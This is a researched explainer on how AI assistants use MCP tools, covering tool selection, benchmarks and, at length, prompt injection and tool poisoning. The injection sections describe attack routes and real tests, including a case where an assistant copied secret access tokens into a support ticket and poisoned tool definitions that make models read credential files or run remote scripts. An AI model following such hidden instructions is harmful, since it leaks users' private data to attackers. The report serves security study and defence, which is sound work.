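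The arguments a tool requires can also help the model choose. If `update_private_entry` requires an entry's title and `move_meeting` requires two dates, the request "Rename my dentist reminder" fits only the first. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for definitions, which asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If not, the developer should add answers to the questions that person would ask.

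A schema can require a date but can't show which optional fields people usually fill in for an urgent support ticket. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) therefore introduced a field for sample calls. In the company's internal tests, these examples raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. OpenAI also recommends examples but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse, so developers have to test them on their own model. Anthropic recommends testing with many tasks drawn from real use.

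Overlapping tools often come from different companies' servers, and a developer can only rewrite the definitions they control. The host can still group each service's tools under a name and description. OpenAI calls such a group a namespace. The host can also restrict the model to some of the tools.

### The cost of a long list

Anthropic gives approximate token counts for the tools from five servers. The last column is calculated from its figures.

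| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The number of tools alone is a poor guide to how much room their definitions take up, since Slack's 11 tools need almost as much as GitHub's 35. In a model with room for 200,000 tokens, all these definitions together would fill more than a quarter of the input before the user typed anything. They would fill less than 6% of the one million tokens that GPT-5.4 can accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

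The model also has to process the definitions each time it runs. The Leeds request about rain took three runs, so with these servers connected the model would process 165,000 tokens of definitions (3 × 55,000), nearly all irrelevant. Providers can reduce this work by reusing earlier processing, but the definitions still take up the same space in the input.

Long lists of tools may also lead a model to choose the wrong one. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A model that confuses those two could send a private message to a whole channel. OpenAI advises developers to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

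The evidence on how much loading every tool definition reduces accuracy is mixed. In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, Claude Opus 4 scored 49% with every definition loaded and 74% when it could search for tools instead. Opus 4.5 went from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on 250 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, with all 36 servers enabled. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*, searching cut token use by 47% but left accuracy the same.

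Newer models may handle long lists better, which would also explain why Opus 4.5 gained less than Opus 4. But the two companies used different tasks, and each was testing a feature it sells. The reduction in token use is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Loading only the likely tools

The simplest remedy is to have the host pick a few likely tools before the model runs. The host compares the user's request with every tool definition and loads the closest matches. It can count shared words, or it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Comparing embeddings can match "rain" with "precipitation". Loading five tools of average size from the table would take about 4,750 tokens instead of 55,000.

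However, the host has to predict before the work starts which tools the model will need. If a user asks, "Should tomorrow's picnic go ahead?", the host might load the calendar tools but not `get_forecast`, because the request doesn't mention the weather.

Tool search lets the model look for tools itself, at any point in the agent loop. In the version that OpenAI's *Tool search* describes, which requires GPT-5.4 or a later model, the Leeds request could go like this:

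1. The developer sends OpenAI all the definitions but marks most of them `defer_loading`.
2. The model reads only the name and description of each group, such as "weather" and "calendar".
3. The model writes a search call that names these two groups.
4. OpenAI's system adds the full definitions from both groups to the end of the input.
5. The model calls `get_forecast` and carries on as before.

Adding the definitions at the end leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the provider can reuse the processing it has already done on that text. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions in each group. If a developer defers a single function that isn't in a group, the model still sees its name and description, so deferring it mostly just leaves out the argument format.

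Anthropic's version, released in beta in November 2025, hides more from the model. Claude starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens, plus any tools the developer keeps loaded. A search matches names and descriptions and typically loads three to five tools, or about 3,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the total input before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Because Claude can't see the hidden tools, Anthropic advises developers to list the kinds of tools available in the system prompt.

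Searching takes an extra step and can fail. If the model doesn't search, or searches for words that don't match the tool's definition, it continues without the tool. Anthropic gives `query_db_orders`, with the description "Execute order query", as an example of a bad definition. A model might still guess what this tool is for if it saw it in a full list, but a word search for "customer purchases" would miss it. Anthropic sees less benefit in tool search for developers with fewer than ten tools.

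### Letting the model write code

Tool search shortens the list of definitions but not the results that tools return. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a user asks an assistant to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the whole transcript as the result of the first call, then writes it out again as an argument to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes when copying the transcript.

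The alternative is for the model to write a program that calls the tools and passes data between them. This invented example looks for meetings next week that rain might disrupt:

```python
for meeting in await list_meetings(week="2026-10-12"):
    forecast = await get_forecast(
        city=meeting["city"], date=meeting["date"]
    )
    if forecast["chance_of_rain"] > 0.5:
        print(meeting["title"], meeting["date"])
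```

The program runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it needs a result from a tool. If there are 20 meetings, the program makes 21 tool calls, but the model runs only twice, once to write the program and once to read the printed list. If the model made the same calls one at a time, it would run 22 times. The code also shows what counts as rain (anything above 50%), which the Leeds request didn't specify.

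In a single illustration from Anthropic, this method cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. On complex research tasks, Anthropic measured a smaller drop, from an average of 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* reports a larger saving in an outside test. The model read 165,000 input tokens instead of 771,000, but produced 2.2 times as many output tokens because it had to write the code. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the bill would shrink by less than the token count.

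OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends code for jobs such as filtering or combining many results. It recommends direct calls when one call is enough, when an action needs approval, or when the model should consider each result before deciding what to do next. Code could do badly on the search for "Sky Blue" in the previous section, because the program would process the results about a football club like any others. Developers also need a secure place to run the code, which takes work to set up and maintain.

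Some developers avoid the problem by using fewer tool servers. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and software libraries more effective.

### Learning what an unclear tool does

Retrieval and tool search work badly if the tool definitions are poor. Hallinan and colleagues built OpaqueToolsBench, a benchmark of tools with missing information, to test whether models can learn what a tool does by trying it.

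| Environment | Tools | What the model isn't told | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions | Two to four per task, for jobs such as fetching the weather | Names and, depending on the version, descriptions or arguments | 150 tasks |
| Chess | Engines that each suggest a move | How strong each engine is, or in which phase of the game it plays well | 1,800 positions |
| Research | Search tools that each cover one subject area | Which area each tool covers | 747 questions |

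In the researchers' method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts tasks, then a second model reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the tool descriptions for the next attempt. For chess and research tasks, the second model also sees the correct answers or a score during training, information that many real hosts would not have.

ToolObserver worked well on simple functions. When GPT-5 had descriptions of the functions but no information about their arguments, it initially solved none of the tasks because it kept calling the functions without arguments. With ToolObserver's descriptions, it solved 86%, close to the 95% it reached with complete documentation. When only meaningless function names were left, it solved 80% with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the real task.

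The results on research questions were less consistent. With only the specialised search tools, ToolObserver raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, almost matching the 22.5% it got with correct descriptions. When GPT-5 also had a tool that searched everything, accuracy rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with correct descriptions. That gain is about two more correct answers out of 747, though the paper says it recovers "a significant portion" of the gap. Two other rewriting methods lowered accuracy, to 15.8% and 17.1%.

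In one chess test, each engine played well in one phase of the game and made random moves the rest of the time. ToolObserver raised the share of turns on which GPT-5 chose the right engine from 23.5% to 40.1%, but some of the engine descriptions it learned were wrong. For example, the opening engine's description recommended it for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it moved at random.

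The tools in this benchmark are also safe to experiment with, whereas a model that tried `move_meeting` to find out what it does would email real people. A host would need a test calendar for this kind of learning.

### When only the description changes

A second chess test shows how strongly descriptions can influence a model's choice of tool. The model had three chess engines with the same interface but different Elo ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400, where higher is stronger. The test changed only the engines' descriptions.

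| Descriptions | GPT-5 chose the strongest engine | GPT-5-mini chose the strongest engine |
|---|---|---|
| No useful information | 24.9% | 25.7% |
| Correct rating for each engine | 100% | 100% |
| Written by Play2Prompt | 0.25% | 22.7% |
| Written by ToolObserver | 29.1% | 28.4% |

With Play2Prompt's descriptions, GPT-5 almost never chose the strongest engine and used the second-best instead. The second-best engine's description gave a search depth of eight plies (single moves by either side), whereas the strongest engine's description mentioned only a "fixed internal search depth". The weakest engine's description included an instruction to always call it when a move was requested, but GPT-5 still chose the engine with the specific and fairly impressive figure. GPT-5-mini did not react the same way, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

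ToolObserver barely helped because it described the engines as having different styles. It described the weakest as best for "a decisive, forcing solution" and the strongest as best for "stabilization and neutralization". None of the three descriptions indicated that one engine was simply better.

If two competing weather services are available in the same assistant, each company writes its own tool's description, and the model has no record of whose forecasts were right. A company could then win more calls by improving its description instead of its forecasts, and users might never learn that there was an alternative. Even an accurate description with no hidden instructions could have this effect.

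The chess test is weak evidence about such markets. It involved two models and three engines, and the rewritten descriptions differed in several ways at once. It also didn't measure the effect of a tool's name or its position in the list. A host could reduce the problem by showing the model independent information about each tool's quality, or by letting the user choose the provider.

### Scores on real tool servers

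*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg et al., 2026) tests how well models choose and use tools on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each of the 1,000 tasks needs three to six calls, usually to more than one server, and the request never names a tool. Each task gives the model 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 that look plausible but aren't needed. These often come from the same servers as the right tools, so the server's name isn't enough to identify the right tool.

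Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks the final answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Each fact earns 1 point, half a point or nothing, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. An answer with three correct facts and one wrong one can pass. In a check of 100 tasks, Gemini's ratings matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

Scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%. In late October 2026, these were some of the scores on the leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark:

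| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% |

The top three are too close to rank with confidence, because each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Part of the rise since the paper comes from a change of method. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judging, allowed retries after temporary tool errors and gave models up to 100 calls per task. Opus 4.5's score rose by 7.5 points, although the model itself had not changed.

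An older benchmark, *MCP-Universe*, also uses real servers. GPT-5 led its published results with 44.16%, but its tasks differ from those in MCP-Atlas, so the scores aren't comparable. MCP-Atlas normally shows a model at most 25 tools, so a high score on it doesn't mean the model can handle several hundred.

Scale AI also sorted the failed tasks by main cause. Tool-use problems caused roughly 48% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the task, for example by stopping too early, caused 23% to 36%. Faulty logic and wrong final answers after correct tool calls made up most of the rest.

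Calling no tool at all was the most common specific failure, at 36% on average. The next three were finishing only part of the task (25.8%), using the right tool with wrong arguments (14.2%) and drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results (8.5%). Picking the wrong tool is not among these four. These averages include weak models and seem to date from when the top score was still 62.3%, so today's best models may fail differently.

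Scale AI's sample task shows how a model can choose the wrong tool. The user wanted the abstract of a research paper and details of the company's most successful advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a database about construction companies, then told the user it couldn't find any campaign data. GPT-5 searched the company's Notion workspace and found three campaigns tied for first place.

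## How can instructions hidden in tool text mislead an assistant?

A language model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the results of tool calls as one text. If someone hides an instruction in an email or a tool definition, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The newest models resist nearly all the attacks in their developers' tests, but attackers who adapt to a defence have got past many defences that looked reliable.

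### Why the model can't just ignore the instructions

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What's in my calendar tomorrow?" A stranger has sent the user an invitation and written in its notes that any AI assistant should email the week's appointments to an outside address. The calendar server returns the notes with the rest of the event, and the host adds them to the model's input. The input now contains two requests in ordinary language, one from the user and one from the stranger.

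The host labels the user's messages and the tool text with their sources, and companies train their models to give the two different weight. But the labels are also tokens in the input, and training makes the model likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee it.

Databases handle a similar problem more strictly. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no such separation. According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned for this reason that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model.

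If a model ignored every instruction in tool results, it could not follow a skill loaded through a tool call or an error message that explains how to correct a call. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user, and attackers write their text to make it judge wrongly.

### Three ways in

| Route | Where the instruction is | Who can put it there | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
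| Outside material | In a tool's result, such as an email or a web page | Anyone whose text the tool might return | The steps after that result |
| Tool poisoning | In a tool definition | Whoever controls the tool server | Any conversation in which the host loads the definition |
| Interference between tools | In one tool's definition or result | Whoever controls that text | Calls to a different tool |

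An honestly built tool can still pass hidden instructions to an assistant if they are in the outside material it retrieves. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker can place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the assistant will later retrieve, without needing access to the user's conversation. The survey cites benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models, though these results predate the models released since April 2026.

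A poisoned tool definition takes effect before the model calls any tool, because the model reads the definitions first. For example, a dishonest weather service could add a harmlessly named argument to its `get_forecast` tool and claim in the description that the argument must contain the contents of a private file. The model might then read the file with another tool and copy its contents into the call. To the user, this would look like a request for a forecast.

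Interference can start from a tool's definition or its result. For example, the weather tool's definition could include a claim that every email must also go to a certain address. The model might then add that address when it calls a legitimate email tool, even if the user never asks about the weather. The email server receives a valid call and can't detect where the extra address came from. MCP's separation between servers doesn't prevent this, because the model receives text from all of them.

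Interference can also happen without an attacker, for example if an honest tool's description tells the model to always call that tool first.

### The dangerous combination

To steal information through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, to read text that the attacker can write, and to have some way of sending data to a place the attacker can see. Any one of these is common and fairly harmless alone. A case involving the database company Supabase, which Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, recount, combined all three:

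1. An attacker opened a support ticket and wrote a message in it for an AI assistant, with instructions to copy a table of secret access tokens into the ticket.
2. The support staff had no permission to read that table, so the message could not have worked on them.
3. A developer, who had connected the coding application Cursor to the database through MCP, asked it to show the latest ticket.
4. The model, a version of Claude, read the message and followed it. The developer's connection used a credential that bypassed the database's access rules, so the query for the tokens succeeded.
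5. The model wrote the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

Gaire and colleagues present this as a real incident but name no victim, and it may have been a demonstration by security researchers. Either way, one tool server supplied all three parts of the combination. The attacker didn't need an email-sending tool, because the assistant could write to a page the attacker could already open.

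Removing any one part would have prevented the theft. The assistant had to read tickets to do its job, but the developer could have limited its credential to the ticket table, which would have kept the tokens out of reach, or made the credential read-only, which would have kept the model from posting them.

An assistant with read-only tools can still leak private data. The model could put private text in a web search query, or show the user a link with an account number in the address, so that clicking it sends the number to the attacker. An assistant with a read-only calendar and a web search tool has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A user who installed the two tools months apart might never consider the risk of combining them.

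Some attacks don't need private data. If an assistant can delete meetings, an instruction in an invitation could get it to clear the user's calendar without sending anything to the attacker.

Cases like this lead Gaire and colleagues to argue that security and safety merge in MCP. Security usually means protection against attackers, and safety means protection against a system's own mistakes. In the Supabase case, the attacker only wrote some text, and the damage came from a model that mistook it for a legitimate request. A model can also cause this kind of leak without an attacker, for instance if it invents a tool argument and sends private data to a public log. Gaire and colleagues therefore want developers to assess together what a model reads and what it can do.

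This argument comes from a literature review, not from new experiments. It fits the Supabase case well, because checking only the ticket, or only the support staff's database permissions, would have missed the problem.

### Four poisoned tools in seven applications

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to MCP systems and scores each one out of ten on five measures, such as how much damage it could do and how many users it could affect. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are subjective, so their tests of real applications are the more useful part of the study.

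In November 2025, they connected seven applications to a malicious server they had built and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. The server offered four kinds of poisoned tool:

- **Private files.** The definition of a calculator asks the model to read files containing credentials and pass on their contents.
- **Logging.** A tool claims priority over all other tools, so that it can record what the user asks and which tools the model calls.
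- **Disguised link.** A bank-balance tool gets the model to show a link that hides its real destination and contains the account number.
- **Remote script.** A tool for changing settings asks the model to download a program from the internet and run it.

In the table, "safe" means the application or its model prevented the attack, "partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" means it succeeded undetected. Cline and Continue are add-ons for a code editor, Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent, and Langflow is a program for building AI workflows.

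| Application | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

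Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 were partial and 5 were unsafe. Four of the unsafe ones involved Cursor. In the file test, Cursor's model read both files and passed on their contents, while the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Cline responded to the same tool with a warning that listed specific concerns about stolen data.

Huang and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that Claude Desktop and Cline are the most secure of the seven. Claude Desktop had three safe results and one partial, but so did Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI, and Cline failed one test completely. Some safe results also have little to do with security. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because, according to the paper, they run in a text terminal that can't show clickable links.

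The remote-script results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers write that Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", but it is unclear whether the hidden text was enough or the user had to ask.

The paper also concludes that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different applications. But the tests can't separate the effect of the application from that of the model, because the applications didn't all use the same model. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cline used that model and one from xAI, Langflow used the older Claude Opus 4, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor chose among several. The paper also attributes many of the safe results to the model's refusal.

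Five of the seven applications accepted tool definitions without checking them for suspicious content, and the other two made only limited checks, a finding that doesn't depend on the model. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, so an application that accepts every definition is likely to accept a poisoned one eventually.

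Models did worse on MCPTox, an older benchmark summarised in the same paper, which used 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 real servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, against an agent running OpenAI's o1-mini. Each of the 20 agents refused less than 3% of the time. An attack can also fail without a refusal, for example because the model never finishes the steps, so the low refusal rates don't mean that nearly all the attacks worked.

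### Seventeen attacks on three hosts

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks in *MCPSECBENCH*, 17 in all, divided among four places where an MCP system can fail: the client, the protocol, the server and the host. They ran each applicable attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on an OpenAI host with the older GPT-4.1, and on Cursor with its default settings.

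Some of the attacks have little to do with hidden instructions. Both attacks on the protocol, one of which intercepts messages between the host and the server, succeeded every time on all three hosts. The next table covers the three routes described above, and its run counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI host | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in outside material | 5 successes, 2 refusals | 0 successes, 0 refusals | 4 successes, 0 refusals |
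| Poisoned definition | 15 successes, 0 refusals | 15 successes, 0 refusals | 15 successes, 0 refusals |
| One tool's text redirecting another ("tool shadowing") | 3 successes, 12 refusals | 8 successes, 7 refusals | 1 success, 14 refusals |

The OpenAI host never refused the attack, so its zero doesn't show that it resists outside material. All 15 of its runs apparently failed for unrelated technical reasons, such as a missing file, which Yang and colleagues count separately. On Claude Desktop, 8 of the 15 runs were neither successes nor refusals. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about this route.

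The result for poisoned definitions is clearer, since the attack worked in all 45 runs. It seems to contradict the study by Huang and colleagues, in which Claude Desktop fully blocked three of the four poisoned tools. The two teams used different Claude models and different poisoned tools, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Neither result is strong evidence of how an assistant would respond to other poisoned tools.

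### Training the model to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that produces malicious instructions during training. The model learns to resist them while still completing the user's legitimate task.

In OpenAI's test with instructions hidden in third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which is presumably the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach for both the training and the test, so a different kind of attacker might do better.

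Training can also make a model too suspicious. If a user asks an assistant to follow the installation steps on a web page, the model should follow them even though they come from outside material. A model that refuses would be safe from injection but could not do the task.

### Detecting injected text

A host can also run a separate program, such as Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields, to check text for injected instructions before the main model reads it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input.

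Detectors often do well against a fixed list of attacks but worse once the attacker adapts to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences by having a language model rewrite the malicious text to get past each one, using a small number of queries. When PIGuard, a purpose-built detector, protected GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack on the fixed list, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of each defence and far more computing power. According to *AutoDojo*, attacks then succeeded at high rates again against many published defences. Real attackers usually know less about a company's filters, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of real attacks.

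Yang and colleagues tried two add-on protections on 11 of their attacks. MCIP, built for MCP, stopped 55.6% of attacks through outside material but only 4.4% of those through poisoned definitions. FAN, a more general system for AI agents, stopped 64.4% of attacks through outside material and doesn't cover poisoned definitions. On the OpenAI host, tool shadowing succeeded in 13 of 15 runs with MCIP and 8 of 15 without it, though the difference may be chance.

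MCIP also raised the average cost of a round of testing from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor. FAN added almost nothing. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which could matter more to users. A strict detector might block a colleague's email that reads "Please move our meeting to Friday and tell the others" because it resembles an attack.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

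Some designs assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what can happen when it is. CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools. The other reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call any tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date. For the Leeds request, the program might look like this:

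```python
forecast = get_forecast(city="Leeds", date="2026-10-08")
if forecast["chance_of_rain"] > 0.5:
    move_meeting(current_date="2026-10-08", new_date="2026-10-09")
```

The first model writes this program before anyone fetches the forecast. If the weather service returns a hidden instruction to email the user's calendar to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send private data to a recipient who shouldn't have it.

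The weather service could still return a false forecast. If it reported an 85% chance of rain on a dry day, the program would move the meeting for no reason. But the design limits the attacker to the actions the user's request allows.

Tool definitions are a harder problem because the planning model has to read them to know which tools exist, so a poisoned definition could influence the program. Someone has to check the definitions before the model reads them, and again if a server changes them.

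The drawback is that the assistant can't handle some ordinary requests. For example, it can't plan how to "do what Anna asks in her email" until it has read the email, and by then untrusted text determines which tools it calls. A developer can let the assistant make a new plan at that point, but this weakens the protection. The developer also has to write rules about which data may go where, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

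Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach called information-flow control. In general, software that uses this approach gives data labels such as "private" or "untrusted", keeps the labels as the data moves, and blocks combinations that the rules forbid. PYMNTS describes FIDES as a deterministic way to prevent injection through outside content, so the block doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

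The evidence for this kind of design is encouraging, but there is less of it than for trained models. *AutoDojo* found that some defences still provided protection when the attacker adapted, especially those that restrict the whole system instead of filtering text. Approval prompts and restricted settings such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode apply the same principle more loosely.

### Why the published success rates are hard to compare

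AI companies publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Here are some of the figures from 2026:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% on average |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
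| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |

The Gray Swan figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The best model from another company in that comparison was Meta's Muse Spark, against which 16.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. TechFeed reports that the benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and that Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. Anthropic therefore helped design a test on which its own models lead, although the outside partners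 make the result more credible than a purely internal one.

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks and different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Results for the same model can differ widely between tests. If the 96.23% in OpenAI's card is GPT-5.6 Sol's score, attacks on that model succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's test, but in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark.

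The number of attempts also changes the result. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, the formula gives 3.0%, compared with the measured 2.0%. It is much less accurate for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on an earlier Gray Swan test, but the formula predicts 99% for 100 attempts. Attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A reader therefore can't convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many.

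Safeguards outside the model make an even larger difference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* shows that these safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of 63. When Anthropic also turned off the model's extended reasoning, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. A developer who runs the same model through an API with their own browser software may not have these safeguards, so attacks could succeed closer to 31.5% of the time.

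How often hidden instructions succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attacker eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Companies also replace their tests. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests, one of them for connectors, because recent models score near the maximum, and Anthropic retired its previous Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. This keeps the tests difficult but makes old and new results impossible to compare directly, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 don't show how much Claude improved in between. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The table has no separate figures for poisoned definitions, the attack that always worked in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

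### Will better models be enough?

The main argument for relying on better models is that they have improved quickly. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a sign that one version of the problem may be over. If models keep improving this way, prompt injection could become like email fraud against employees, which companies never eliminate but can usually manage.

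The opposing argument is that a low average success rate doesn't limit the damage from the attacks that work. Attackers can buy access to the same assistant, test different texts on their own account, and send only one that works. Even without this preparation, if someone sent a malicious email to 100,000 users whose assistants each had a 0.2% chance of following it, about 200 attacks would succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and PYMNTS describes the risk as meaningful even if an adaptive attacker succeeds only 1% of the time.

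The argument for system design is stronger when a single successful attack would do serious harm, because better training makes success less likely but the assistant's access determines how much harm it can do. For an assistant that reads public web pages and has no private data, a failure rate of 0.2% is probably acceptable. For one with the credential from the Supabase case, one success in 500 attempts would be enough to expose every token in the table.

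## Can a user trust the software behind a tool?

A user can rarely inspect the software behind a tool, so enabling the tool means trusting whoever wrote, published and maintains that software. The software can leak a password or open the wrong file even if the model does everything right. Most of the problems researchers found in 2026, such as programs that send secrets to the wrong address and packages that nobody maintains, also occur in other software.

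Much of the evidence comes from security vendors who gain customers if people worry about tool servers, including OX Security, PromptArmor, Corelight, Glow Security and Cycode. Their direct observations, such as a list of the packages a server ran with, deserve more weight than their estimates of how many systems are at risk.

### Mistakes in honest code

Suppose a company runs a calendar server inside its internal network, and the server has a tool that imports public holidays from a web address the model supplies. If the server fetches any address it receives, someone who can influence the model can make the server fetch internal pages that outsiders can't open. Security researchers call this flaw server-side request forgery.

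Five organisations fixed flaws of this type in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported the flaws in all five organisations' servers.

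Google's case is the best documented because it has an official advisory. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without restriction and didn't check which machine an address led to. The advisory rates this flaw 8.0 out of 10. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and guards against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a domain name points to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one afterwards.

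The details of the JPMorgan case come from Mohiuddin himself. The bank's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages, but only one checked the address against a list of approved domains. The other fetched any address it was given. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation apparently introduced the flaw.

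In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and he now considers the prediction confirmed. His five cases show that the flaw is easy to introduce, but he went looking for it, so they don't show how common it is. He also says that five US federal MCP servers have unresolved findings, including a server for veterans' benefit claims.

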